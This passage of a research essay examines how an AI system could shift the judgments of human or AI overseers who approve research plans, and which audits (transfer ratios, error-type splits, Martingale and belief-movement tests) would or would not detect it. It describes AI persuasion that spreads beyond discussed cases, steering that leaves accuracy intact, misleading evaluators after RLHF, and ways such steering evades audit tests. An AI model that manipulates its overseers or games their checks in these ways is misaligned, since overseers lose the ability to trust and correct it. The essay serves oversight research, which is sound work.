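Pointing out an inconsistency in people's views can change their opinions on issues nobody discussed. Coppock and Green found people who said they wanted a smaller government but more spending on education, and pointed out the inconsistency to half of them. Those who preferred smaller government then wanted less spending in five other areas, by 0.17 points on a scale from −1 to 1, and by 0.15 in a replication. Unlike an opinion piece, an AI that talks with an overseer every day can respond to what the overseer has just said, and it may ask for consistency with a sound precedent or a bad one.

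The effects of conversations seem to spread further than those of opinion pieces. Coppock and Green mention an earlier experiment in which doorstep conversations about transgender rights also changed opinions on gay rights. The best evidence about AI comes from *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024). People described a conspiracy theory they believed, then had three rounds of conversation with GPT-4 Turbo, which tried to argue them out of it. A control group talked with the AI about an unrelated topic. Belief in the theory they had discussed fell by 16.8 points more than belief in the control group, on a scale from 0 to 100.

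In the same experiment, participants rated 15 widespread conspiracy theories before and after the conversation. Average belief in the theories that the conversation had not covered fell by 3.05 points, while it rose by 1.64 in the control group. The difference of 4.7 points is about 28% of the effect on the discussed theory. For theories that a participant believed at the start, where belief had more room to fall, the difference was 6.1 points, or about 36%. Some of the effect on undiscussed theories remained two months later.

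A professional fact-checker rated 127 of 128 sampled claims by the AI as true, so the change in belief is about as close to genuine learning as such experiments produce. Even so, the transfer ratio was roughly 0.3, far below the 0.9 in the running example. An auditor who treated every ratio under 0.5 as suspicious would flag these people even though they were persuaded by accurate arguments. The effect may also not spread reliably. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) describes similar conversations in the days after the attempted assassination of Donald Trump and the killing of Charlie Kirk. One to two months later, belief in conspiracy theories that hadn't been discussed was lower in some analyses but not in others.

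The effects of misleading conversations also spread to topics that weren't discussed. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) recruited people who were unsure about a conspiracy theory and randomly assigned the AI to argue for or against it. In a study with 1,092 participants, they used a version of GPT-4o without most of its safeguards. Belief rose by 13.6 points when the AI argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against. An automated fact-check found that more than a quarter of the AI's claims in favour of the theories were false. Belief in other conspiracy theories that the conversations hadn't covered also rose when the AI argued for the theory and fell when it argued against.

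That last result is the most direct evidence that transfer doesn't distinguish learning from corruption, but it comes from an exploratory analysis. The comparison shows that the direction of the argument affected undiscussed beliefs, but because every participant talked with an AI that was trying to persuade them, it can't show how much either kind of conversation changed those beliefs relative to no persuasion.

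Influence might spread to undiscussed cases through trust. In the same study, people's trust in AI rose after both kinds of conversation, by 0.52 points on a seven-point scale when the AI had argued for the conspiracy and by 0.37 when it had argued against it. Costello and colleagues found across all four of their studies that people who trusted AI more at the start changed their minds more readily in either direction. An overseer whose trust has risen may well approve more of the AI's plans of every kind without learning anything about research.

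Influence can also reach people who don't feel that anyone is arguing with them. AIhub's *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (2023) describes experiments in which people used an AI writing assistant that favoured one side of an issue. They moved towards that side, and most of them didn't notice the bias. The same research group later ran two preregistered experiments with 2,582 participants in all, and *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* reports that attitudes again moved towards the position in the assistant's autocomplete suggestions. The issues included the death penalty and voting rights for felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Most participants were again unaware of the influence, according to an earlier version of the study, *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude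 Shift on Societal Issues*.

This replicates the original finding on new issues, though not independently. The reported shifts concern the issue people were writing about, so they are evidence of influence on discussed cases, not of spread to others. That distinction would matter less if an overseer used such an assistant to draft the review guidelines, because the overseer would then be writing about the standard itself.

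A person's standard can shift without any argument. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* reports an experiment in which people judged whether sets of 12 faces were more happy or more sad. They gave their own answer, saw a biased AI's answer, and could then change theirs. Over 300 trials, working with the AI increased people's own bias. Since they answered each set before seeing the AI's answer, the added bias in those first answers must have carried over from earlier sets. A research overseer's sense of "acceptable risk" could shift in much the same way after reading hundreds of an AI's risk ratings.

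### How far it spreads in AI overseers

When the overseer is a language model, text that accumulates in a conversation can change its judgments. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, measured this in three stages. They asked a model a question, gave it something to do, and asked the question again. They write the change as

p(y | x, ∅) → p(y | x, c)

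where x is the question, y the answer, ∅ an empty context and c the text the model has accumulated. They measured behaviour in the same way, by asking the model to carry out a task in which its choice of tool or action implied a position. For example, it might say whether it supports veganism, and separately choose a restaurant. Another model, GPT-5-mini, judged which position the action reflected.

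In some runs, two models debated a moral dilemma or a request with safety implications, or one tried to persuade the other over ten rounds. In other runs, nobody tried to persuade the model, which read up to 80,000 words of political writing or researched a political topic on the web, and then answered 51 survey questions on issues like gun control and abortion. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the model's stated belief changed, then the percentage in which its behaviour changed. The persuasion figures are for models that tried to persuade with facts.

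| Model | Debate | Persuasion | Reading | Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 / 40.6 | 72.7 / 43.3 | 13.5 / 10.1 | 1.7 / 9.9 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 24.9 / 40.0 | 27.2 / 37.8 | 18.4 / 17.8 | 10.6 / 14.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4 / 17.8 | 24.4 / 19.4 | 6.7 / 15.6 | 5.3 / 10.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4 / 23.9 | 37.8 / 25.0 | 12.2 / 9.1 | 10.1 / 8.1 |
| Grok 4 | – | – | 27.2 / 23.3 | 10.8 / 24.7 |
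| Gemini 2.5 Pro | – | – | 13.0 / 25.6 | 9.5 / 23.6 |

These models date from 2025, and the numbers for current ones may be quite different, but the gap between stated belief and behaviour matters more here than the exact figures. In 9 of the 20 pairs, behaviour changed more often than stated belief. After web research, GPT-5 changed its stated position in 1.7% of cases and its behaviour in 9.9%, so an audit of its stated positions alone would have detected almost no change. After persuasion, its stated position changed more often than its behaviour, so the same audit would have overstated the change in its behaviour.

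In the persuasion runs, stated beliefs changed in the first few rounds and then levelled off, while behaviour kept changing. An auditor who saw the stated beliefs settle might wrongly conclude that the influence had stopped. An auditor checking an AI overseer that approves or blocks research plans should therefore look at the approvals themselves.

The debate and persuasion runs tested models only on the question they had been arguing about. They show that the influence often carries over from what a model says to what it does, but they can't show whether it spreads to other questions. The reading runs come closer to testing that, because a model read a whole book and then answered questions on many topics. Stated beliefs moved in the political direction of the text.

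Geng and colleagues tested whether passages on a topic caused the change on that topic by blanking out the sentences closest in meaning to each survey question. With conservative texts, Grok 4 changed its answer in 90% of cases, both before and after the 200 closest sentences were removed. They conclude that the shift comes more from the framing of the whole text than from specific information. If so, the influence spread to matters that the remaining text barely discusses.

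The rest of that test fits the conclusion less well. When Grok 4 read only the 50 closest sentences from the conservative texts, its answer also changed in 90% of cases, so specific passages were enough to change it. For DeepSeek V3.1, removing 200 sentences lowered the share of changed answers from 16.7% to 6.7% for conservative texts but raised it from 10% to 27.8% for progressive texts. With three texts and ten questions on each side, a few answers could account for these differences. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that closeness in meaning is a crude measure of which sentences are informative.

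Training can affect a model more broadly than reading does, and the effects last longer because training changes the model itself, whereas accumulated text disappears when someone starts a new conversation. Geng and colleagues compare their result with *Emergent Misalignment* (Betley, Tan and colleagues, 2025), which found that fine-tuning a language model on a narrow task (training it further on a limited set of examples) can make it misaligned across a broad range of situations.

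If an AI system talks an AI overseer into approving some plans, and developers then retrain the overseer on its own recent verdicts, the overseer may become more lenient about plans that nobody discussed. The transfer ratio would then look healthy even though the overseer had learned no reason that applied to those plans. An auditor should therefore treat transfer as weaker evidence of learning when the overseer has been retrained this way. Comparing the overseer with a frozen copy from before the retraining would still reveal the total change.

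### What spreading costs the persuader

Influence that spreads is easier to detect in the total change in approvals. Suppose the overseer reviews 1,000 similar plans a year and discusses 100 of them with the AI. Local persuasion produces 20 extra approvals. If the influence spreads as in the running example, it also adds approvals for 18% of the other 900 plans, or 162 more, for a total of 182. In a random sample of the year's plans, the approval rate would be up by 2 percentage points with local persuasion and by about 18 with influence that spreads. An audit of a few hundred plans could easily miss the smaller increase but would be very unlikely to miss the larger one.

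The gap still doesn't show who is right, but it gives the auditor a reason to investigate and many more changed verdicts to examine. More of those verdicts will concern plans with a known outcome, where a bad standard can produce visible mistakes. Reference overseers can also study the standard as they reflect. Someone who has absorbed a general rule can often write it down, and others can then challenge it more directly than they could challenge one approval among hundreds. This helps less if the standard has shifted without the overseer noticing, as with the faces.

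A general standard is also an imprecise way for an AI to get the judgments it wants. An overseer who now accepts the cheap control will also accept it in plans the AI would rather see rejected, including those from competing systems. And if Coppock and Green's results hold for overseers, getting one to apply a new view widely is harder than getting one to agree on a single case.

These drawbacks arise only if some reviewers haven't worked with the AI and can serve as a comparison. If every reviewer in an organisation works with the same AI, their approval rates will rise together and the 18-point gap will disappear. The gap can also disappear if reviewers who have worked with the AI write guidelines that the others follow.

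An auditor can learn more from transfer by also testing cases where the lesson shouldn't apply. Suppose the cheap control works for cell cultures but not for tissue samples. An overseer who understands why will approve more of the cell-culture plans but no more of the tissue plans, while one who has merely become more relaxed about controls will approve more of both. Even if their transfer ratios on cell-culture plans were identical, the auditor could distinguish them by their decisions on tissue plans. But the auditor has to know in advance where the lesson stops applying, and on a new research question, the AI may be the only one that claims to know.

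## Can judgments be steered while accuracy on checkable cases stays intact?

A persuader can greatly change how often an overseer says yes without making the overseer any less accurate. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011), the standard demonstration from economics, describes a prosecutor who wants convictions and a judge who wants correct verdicts. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge considers wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals equally bad, so she convicts when the probability of guilt is at least 50%.

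The prosecutor must report whatever he finds, but he decides whom to subpoena, which forensic tests to run, and what to ask an expert witness. If he doesn't investigate, the judge acquits everyone, because each defendant is only 30% likely to be guilty. If his investigation always reveals the truth, she convicts 30% of them.

The prosecutor gets more convictions from a less precise investigation. Out of 100 defendants, it flags all 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are innocent. A flagged defendant is therefore guilty with probability 50%, and the judge convicts. The other 40 are certainly innocent, so she acquits them. She convicts 60% of defendants even though she knows that 70% are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to win convictions.

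| Per 100 defendants | No investigation | Prosecutor's investigation | Fully revealing investigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convictions | 0 | 60 | 30 |
| Guilty defendants acquitted | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Innocent defendants convicted | 0 | 30 | 0 |
| Correct verdicts | 70 | 70 | 100 |

If he flagged more innocent people, a flagged defendant would be less than 50% likely to be guilty, and the judge would acquit everyone again. At exactly 50% she has no preference, and Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that she then does what the prosecutor wants. This assumption matters little, because if he flags 29 innocent defendants instead of 30, a flagged defendant is 50.8% likely to be guilty, and she prefers to convict all 59 people he flags.

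Her accuracy is 70% with or without the prosecutor's investigation. Among flagged defendants she is right half of the time whether she convicts or acquits, so switching to conviction doesn't change her accuracy. If the investigation flags only 29 innocent defendants, her accuracy rises to 71%. A rational judge who understands where the evidence comes from can't expect to do worse by having it, because she could ignore it. With such an overseer, the accuracy signature would appear only by chance, however strong the steering.

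Her average belief doesn't change either (0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 0% = 30%), so a test for predictable movement in her beliefs would also find nothing. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that rationality places only this limit on the beliefs a persuader can produce. As long as the average stays the same, the persuader can choose how the individual beliefs are distributed to suit the decision.

### Splitting the errors by type

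The judge's total accuracy stays the same even though the kind of mistake she makes changes completely. She makes 30 errors per 100 defendants with or without the investigation, but without it she acquits 30 guilty people, and with it she convicts 30 innocent ones. An auditor who counts the two kinds of error separately will see the change.

The same split works for research plans. Suppose 50 of the 100 checkable plans are sound and 50 are unsound. Before exposure, the overseer wrongly rejects 10 sound plans and wrongly approves 10 unsound ones. Afterwards, it's 2 and 18. Accuracy is 80% both times, but approvals have gone from 50 to 66. If only 8 verdicts changed in each group, all toward approval, neither shift is likely to be due to chance, but the 8 gains in accuracy on sound plans cancel the 8 losses on unsound ones in the overall comparison.

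The auditor needs outcomes for plans the overseer would reject as well as those they would approve. If laboratories carry out only approved plans, nobody finds out which rejected plans were sound. An influence that made the overseer far too strict would then look like an improvement, because fewer of the approved plans would fail.

A change in the mix of errors doesn't prove corruption. An overseer might learn that rejecting a sound plan delays a treatment by a year, and reasonably accept more wrong approvals to avoid that. Corruption is hard to establish even in the judge's case. If she reflected for longer on the same file, she would uphold every conviction, because convicting is a defensible response to that evidence, but she would reverse half of them if she also had the evidence that the prosecutor chose not to collect. Comparison with a reference overseer who reflects for longer therefore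 exposes this kind of steering only if the reference overseer has materials beyond those the AI selected.

The more evidence an overseer demands, the less a persuader can shift her judgments. Suppose the judge thinks a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal. She convicts only if the probability of guilt is at least 10/11, or 91%, so the prosecutor can get just 3 innocent defendants convicted along with the 30 guilty ones. In general, the highest conviction rate he can reach is the prior probability of guilt divided by her threshold, which is 0.3/0.5 = 60% in the original example and 0.3/0.91 = 33% here. Her own weighted score is again unchanged, because 3 errors weighted 10 each are as bad as 30 errors weighted 1 each. Plain accuracy rises from 70% to 97%, so an auditor who measured only accuracy would record a large improvement.

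Overseers' stated confidence can also help reveal steering. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that when the investigation is designed to be best for the prosecutor, the judge is certain whenever she acquits and exactly on the borderline whenever she convicts. Ordinary evidence would rarely produce this pattern. An auditor could record overseers' confidence along with their verdicts and look for approvals that cluster just above the threshold, but this works only if overseers can report their confidence fairly accurately.

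Error type is only one way to divide the mistakes. An overseer could still wrongly reject 10 plans and wrongly approve 10, but all 10 wrong approvals could now be for plans that give the AI wider access to laboratory equipment. There are about 5 × 10²⁰ ways to get 20 of 100 cases wrong, and all of them give 80% accuracy. The auditor can't try one split after another until something turns up, because 20 independent tests at the usual 5% level have a 64% chance of producing at least one false alarm. It is better to choose a few splits in advance, based on which errors would do the most harm and which would benefit the system.

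### What the prosecutor example assumes

The prosecutor openly commits to an investigation and then reports the result honestly. Kamenica and Gentzkow admit this is a strong assumption, but they list settings where it roughly holds. For example, the US Supreme Court requires prosecutors to disclose material evidence that favours the accused, and leading medical journals consider a randomised trial only if the researchers registered it before enrolling anyone. They also prove that no other form of communication between the same two people would give the prosecutor more, so 60% is the most he can achieve if the judge is rational and shares his prior. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* examines a weaker form of commitment, in which the sender can sometimes replace the official report with a message of its choice and the receiver can't tell when.

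An AI system makes no such promise, but it resembles the committed prosecutor in that the way it selects evidence stays much the same until its developers update it. The bigger difference is that the overseer may not know how it selects evidence. In a later review of the field, Kamenica (2019) states explicitly that the theory concerns people who understand how the information is generated and respond to it rationally.

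When that understanding is wrong, accuracy does fall. Suppose the investigation flags 42 of the 70 innocent defendants, but the judge still believes it flags 30. She convicts all 72 flagged defendants, and her accuracy drops from 70% to 58%. A wrong prior has a similar effect. If she thought 40% of defendants were guilty, the prosecutor could flag two-thirds of the innocent, she would convict about 77% of all defendants, and her accuracy would be about 53%. *Bayesian persuasion with heterogeneous priors*, by Alonso and Câmara, develops the theory for people who start from different beliefs. Checking accuracy can therefore reveal that an overseer misjudges the evidence or the base rate, but not that a persuader is steering an overseer who has both right.

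The example also depends on the judge having to choose between two verdicts. If she imposed a fine proportional to the probability of guilt, the average fine would be the same under every investigation, because her average belief is always 30%. Overseers who rate plans on a scale with many levels are thus harder to steer in this way than overseers who approve or reject, unless somebody later uses a cutoff to turn the ratings into approvals and rejections.

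### Advice that kept its scores

In a recent experiment, AI models that recommended shares kept their quality scores while their advice became less suitable. *AgentDrift* (Wu, Koshiyama and colleagues, 2026) replayed financial conversations with ten users, each 23 steps long, through seven language models. At each step, the model could look up market data and news before ranking shares from a list of ten. One version used correct data. The other reversed the risk scores so that speculative shares looked safe, altered the volatility figures to match, and added slanted headlines and a very risky fund labelled as safe. The models were in the position of an overseer who forms judgments from material that someone else has shaped.

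The usual quality score measures how closely a model's ranking matches an expert ranking of how useful each share is. With corrupted data, this score was 0.99 to 1.25 times its value with correct data, so it barely fell for any model and rose for several. But the models recommended at least one share that was too risky for the customer in 65–93% of turns, compared with 46–78% with correct data.

The score didn't detect this because it used the same expert ranking for every customer. Risky shares such as Amazon had grades close to those of safer ones such as Verizon, so replacing one with the other didn't lower the score. When Wu and colleagues gave no credit for shares above the customer's risk limit, the models kept only 51–74% of their original quality. Adjusting the expert ranking to each customer's risk profile wasn't enough to show the drop, as the ratio to original quality stayed between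 0.96 and 1.24.

In a test of one model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, slanted headlines alone changed the recommendations significantly even though all the numbers were correct, while the quality score stayed level. Across all seven models and 1,563 turns with corrupted data, no model explicitly questioned whether the data was reliable.

The experiment is better evidence about scores than about persuasion, because corrupted data misled the models rather than a persuasive adviser. Wu and colleagues deliberately made the corruption extreme, and unsuitable recommendations were already common with only ten shares to choose from. They could also define "too risky for this customer" in advance, whereas an auditor of research plans has to guess which neglected quality might be getting worse.

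### Cases that nobody can check

Influence could also affect only the judgments that can't be checked independently. A laboratory can establish whether a test detects contamination, but not whether a project's benefits justify experiments on animals or how much long-term environmental risk is worth taking. An overseer might keep getting 80% of the checkable plans right, or improve to 86% because the AI teaches some true facts about laboratory methods, while adopting a much worse standard for the questions that can't be checked.

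The plans an auditor can check are the ones whose outcomes arrive quickly and clearly, so they aren't a random sample of all plans. To draw a conclusion about the others, the auditor has to assume that the overseer judges both kinds in the same way. That assumption is partly true, since an overseer who has become careless will probably be careless everywhere. It is least plausible for questions of value, where getting the facts right isn't enough to decide the answer.

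Passing the accuracy test is weaker evidence that a system is harmless when more corrupting systems affect only uncheckable cases, and nobody has measured how many do. Suppose again that 10% of systems corrupt their overseers and that 95% of harmless systems pass the test. If 40% of corrupting systems affect only uncheckable cases, and the test catches all the others, a pass lowers the probability of corruption from 10% to 4.5%. If the share is 90%, a pass lowers it only to 9.5%.

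Ordinary training could increase that share. When an outcome proves an overseer wrong, the overseer becomes wary of the argument that led to the mistake, and the system gets fewer approvals by using it. This correction never happens for arguments about questions that can't be checked. Similarly, the booking assistant that Williams and colleagues trained shifted to a kind of manipulation that their filter was less likely to catch.

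An auditor can detect some shifts in judgment by asking overseers for their factual estimates and their standards separately. Suppose an overseer puts the chance of a harmful release at 6% both before and after exposure to the AI, but raises the highest acceptable risk from 5% to 10%. The verdict switches from rejection to approval even if the estimate is accurate. The separate answers would show that the standard changed, but not whether the new one is better. Some cases also become checkable years later, when an auditor who has kept the old verdicts can score them. By then, the overseer may have approved hundreds more plans.

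### Persuasion with true statements

The largest experiments so far suggest that very persuasive AI systems make more false claims, but that these claims may not be what persuades people. If so, fact-checking what an AI tells its overseers may not be a strong safeguard against persuasion.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 people in the UK talk with one of 19 language models about political issues, and checked 466,769 of the models' claims. The most effective instruction, to focus on facts and evidence, moved opinions by 10.6 percentage points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. It also made the most persuasive models less accurate. For example, 62% of the claims made by one version of GPT-4o were accurate with this instruction, compared with 78% under other instructions.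 The researchers also used a second model to pick the most persuasive of at least 12 candidate replies at each turn. For open models, this added 2.3 percentage points of persuasion and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points.

The number of factual claims predicted persuasion best, accounting for 44% of the variation between conditions. The false claims seem to have been a by-product of making so many. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a model to use fabricated information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Conversations with more false claims also weren't more persuasive once they controlled for the total number of claims. In the most persuasive conditions, the models made about 22 claims per conversation, and 30% were inaccurate. That still leaves around 16 accurate claims, compared with about 5 in an average conversation.

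A system that knows more relevant facts might therefore persuade just as well without the errors. Among models given the same conversational training, the larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate. However, size alone doesn't guarantee accuracy. GPT-4.5, one of the largest models in the experiments, made inaccurate claims more than 30% of the time in one study.

Costello and colleagues tested how telling an AI to use only accurate and truthful arguments affects its ability to change people's belief in conspiracy theories. In one study, they told ordinary GPT-4o to argue for a theory that the participant was unsure about, without this restriction, and belief rose by 11.9 points. In another study, they added the restriction, and belief rose by 4.6 points. The restriction made little difference when the model argued against the theories, with belief falling by 11.0 points with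 it and 12.9 points without it.

Part of this reduction came from the 15% of conversations in which the model either refused to argue for the theory or started presenting accurate facts and ended up arguing against it. Belief in the theory fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. When the model did argue for the theory, the share of its claims that were plainly false fell by about three-quarters, from 22.8% to 5.9%, but it kept 64% of its original persuasive effect.

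The model could do this by emphasising suggestive facts, leaving out context, or combining true statements so that they implied something false. Psychologists call this "paltering". Costello and colleagues distinguish the truth of each claim from the truth of the overall conclusion, and find that the first may be a poor guide to the second. Their fact-checker was an AI model and about 6% of the claims were still false, so the experiment doesn't quite isolate persuasion by true statements. But most of the theories were false, which limits how many true facts can support them. A disputed research plan may have plenty of true facts on both sides, so a system restricted to true statements could have far more to choose from than it did in the experiment.

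When Costello and colleagues gave some newer models permission to invent evidence, the models behaved very differently. About 41% of the claims Claude Opus 4.6 made for the theories were false, and belief rose by 23.2 points. Gemini 3 Pro made false claims 89% of the time but raised belief by only 16.1 points. Two models are too few to establish a pattern, but the result fits the view that false claims add little to persuasion. GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theories despite its instructions, and belief fell by 14.0 points. Its developer had evidently found a way to stop it from promoting most false conclusions, which protects better than checking its claims one at a time.

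People have misled each other with accurate information on a much larger scale. *Quantifying the impact of misinformation and vaccine-skeptical content on Facebook* (Allen, Watts and Rand, 2024) estimated the effects of 13,206 links shared during the rollout of COVID-19 vaccines, using experiments on 18,725 people, crowdsourcing and machine learning. Fact-checkers had flagged some of the links as misinformation, but others were unflagged stories that still made vaccines look dangerous, such as a report about a healthy young person who died after vaccination. A reader could believe every word of that story and still badly overestimate the risk, because it leaves out the millions of vaccinated people who were fine.

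CIDRAP's *Study*, a news item on the research, reports that the unflagged stories lowered people's intention to get vaccinated by 2.28 percentage points per Facebook user and the flagged ones by 0.05. MIT Sloan's *Misleading COVID-19 headlines from mainstream sources did more harm on Facebook* (2024) explains that the unflagged stories had a larger total effect because far more people saw them, although they were less persuasive per view. These are estimates of intentions, not counts of missed vaccinations. For an auditor, they suggest that removing false statements removes the strongest individual messages but may leave most of the influence in place.

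### When the accuracy signature would appear

Accuracy falls when the persuader argues for a wrong answer to a question the auditor can check. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) describes an online quiz in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to persuade people to choose particular answers. People became more accurate when it argued for the right answer and less accurate when it argued for the wrong one. Its influence weakened over repeated interactions, so long exposure may be somewhat less of a concern.

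Training on feedback might also teach a system to cause such errors. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers train a model to give answers that people, or an automatic stand-in for them, rate highly. They asked 35 experienced readers to judge a model's answers about long texts within three minutes, and 10 students to judge its computer programs within ten minutes. The evaluators saw outputs from before and after training, without knowing which was which. For the reading task, Wen and colleagues tried two reward signals, one trained on judgments of that task and the other on people's general preferences between chatbots.

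| Task and reward | Evaluators' errors, before → after | Wrong outputs accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

After the model was trained, evaluators' approval rate rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, although its outputs were hardly more often correct. The trained model gave more consistent arguments for wrong answers and invented more believable evidence. Its faulty programs often passed the few tests that evaluators wrote. An auditor who compared the evaluators' verdicts with the right answers would have seen their accuracy fall, and would have seen it more clearly by counting the wrong outputs they accepted.

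Later work has weakened this result considerably. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and reported major bugs that made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. They fixed the bugs in one of the three settings and found no evidence there for the original claim. They don't dispute that rewarding approval can encourage a system to mislead people. If they are right about the bugs, the table still shows how evaluators coped with outputs from a model that had exploited a flawed reward, but it is weak evidence about what normal training produces.

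Wen and colleagues' measurements also differ from a drift audit. Their evaluators made more mistakes because the outputs had become harder to judge, and nothing in the experiment suggests that the evaluators' standards changed. An auditor who retested the same people on a fixed set of old cases might have found them as accurate as before. An audit can catch this kind of failure only if its checkable cases include recent work from the system the overseers are judging. The auditor still needs the fixed set to tell whether the overseers or the cases have changed.

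## Would a test of how beliefs move over time catch the steering?

Suppose a reviewer thinks a research plan is 30% likely to be sound but expects to be more confident after discussing it with the AI tomorrow. If the reviewer has good reason to expect favourable evidence, that reason should count today, so 30% is too low. A rational reasoner's expected future belief equals their present belief, which statisticians call the martingale property.

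A pilot experiment shows why. Suppose the pilot succeeds for 80% of sound plans and 20% of unsound ones. Out of 100 plans like this one, 30 are sound and 24 of those succeed, while 70 are unsound and 14 of those succeed. The reviewer should then be 63% confident after a success (24 out of 38) and 10% confident after a failure (6 out of 62). The average, weighted by how often each result occurs, is still 30%, because the pilot sorts the plans into two groups without changing how many are sound.

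An overseer's belief may move a long way, but nobody should be able to predict the direction from what the overseer already knows. If overseers' beliefs do move predictably after exposure, they may be misreading the evidence, have started with the wrong beliefs, or be influenced by something other than evidence. An auditor can look for such movement without knowing the right answers, which makes the test appealing for questions whose answers nobody can check.

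### The Martingale Score

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, turned this property into a test for language models. They fit the line

Δb = β1·b_prior + β0 + ε

where b_prior is the belief before reasoning, Δb is the change in belief, β0 is the intercept and ε is the error. The score is the slope, β1, which should be zero for a rational reasoner. A positive slope means that beliefs tend to move further in the direction they already leaned, which He and colleagues call entrenchment. With a score of 0.1, a belief that starts 50 points higher than another gains 5 points more.

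He and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, on forecasting questions, contested opinions from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, and decisions about which papers a machine-learning conference should accept. The models either reasoned step by step or debated a copy of themselves. Another model estimated the tested model's belief after each step.

The score was positive in 51 of the 54 step-by-step set-ups. It averaged 0.037 for forecasting, 0.086 for paper decisions and 0.103 for contested opinions. These figures are for a single step, so the effect could add up over a long chain of reasoning. The three negative scores all came from paper decisions where the model was instructed to argue only for its existing view. Entrenchment should have been strongest there, so the score may not always measure what it is meant to.

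In their tests, He and colleagues found that higher Martingale Scores went with worse forecasts. They measured forecasting error with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 0.25 for someone who always answers 50%. In step-by-step forecasting, the error was slightly below 0.25 at a Martingale Score of zero and above 0.25 at a score of 0.04. This is a correlation across models and instructions, and they did not find it for paper acceptance decisions, perhaps because those decisions are themselves unreliable.

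They also ran a few tests on the flattering version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025. It scored 0.070 on contested opinions, compared with 0.067 for the version they tested in May, although the instructions differed somewhat. The score measures movement towards the model's own starting belief, so it isn't surprising that flattery hardly affected it.

Someone who steers overseers towards approval could also leave the slope at zero. Suppose talking with the AI raises every belief by 10 points, from 20% to 30%, from 50% to 60% and from 80% to 90%. The line is then flat, with β1 = 0 and β0 = 0.10, so the overseer gets the same score as a perfectly rational reasoner. This follows from the equation, but He and colleagues didn't test it. Their proof shows that a rational reasoner's intercept should also be zero on average, so an auditor could check the intercept as well as the slope.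 But the intercept is hard to interpret when the slope isn't zero, because it then describes only beliefs that start at 0%. The average change over all cases is a simpler check for a push in one direction.

He and colleagues suggest that developers could also train models to improve their Martingale Score. Training an AI overseer this way would create the Goodhart pressure described earlier, and the overseer could most easily score zero by never changing its beliefs.

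### Movement and uncertainty

Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, derive a different test from the same property. They measure movement as the sum of the squared changes in a person's belief, and uncertainty as b(1 − b), where b is the probability the person assigns. Uncertainty is highest at 50% and zero at 0% and 100%. On average, a rational person's movement equals the reduction in their uncertainty. Someone who keeps changing their mind without becoming more certain is probably overreacting, and someone who becomes very certain with little movement is probably underreacting.

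For example, suppose someone tosses two fair coins, one after the other, and an observer tracks the probability of two heads. It starts at 25%, so the initial uncertainty is 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875. If the first coin lands tails, the belief drops to 0% and stays there, for a movement of 0.0625. If it lands heads, the belief rises to 50% and then goes to either 0% or 100%, for a movement of 0.3125. The two cases are equally likely, so the average movement is also 0.1875.

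For a single change from b to b′, movement minus uncertainty reduction equals

(2b − 1)(b − b′)

which is positive when beliefs move back towards 50% and negative when they move away from it. It is always zero when b is 50%. An overseer whose belief goes from 50% to 75% on every plan therefore passes, although the direction is completely predictable. Augenblick and Rabin point this out themselves and say that other tests are better at detecting drift towards one side.

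People also fail the test when nobody is trying to persuade them. Augenblick and Rabin analysed the predictions of more than 3,000 forecasters about nearly 300 geopolitical events, and found 20% more movement in beliefs than reduction in uncertainty. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) reports that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence, both in an experiment and in betting and financial markets. An auditor therefore has to compare exposed overseers with unexposed overseers who have seen evidence of similar strength, rather than expect zero excess movement.

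A steady rise in one person's belief may be rational. Augenblick and Rabin describe a politician who will win an election unless he makes a gaffe first. Each day without a gaffe makes victory slightly more likely. If he starts with a 50% chance, half the time a rational observer's belief rises gradually to 100% without ever falling. An overseer who trusts a system slightly more after each week without a failure would show the same pattern. The auditor has to look at many histories, including those where trust collapsed, to tell whether the rises were justified.

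The test needs a fair amount of data. As a rule of thumb, Augenblick and Rabin use their main statistical test only when total movement is at least 3. A change of 20 percentage points contributes 0.04, so an auditor would need 75 changes of that size.

### The two tests on AI agents

*LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains* (Akke, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applied both tests to five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The models repeatedly chose their next experiments, for instance to find a better protein or a more efficient reaction, and received the results from existing data. Another model read their reasoning and estimated how likely they thought each ingredient or setting was to be part of the best combination.

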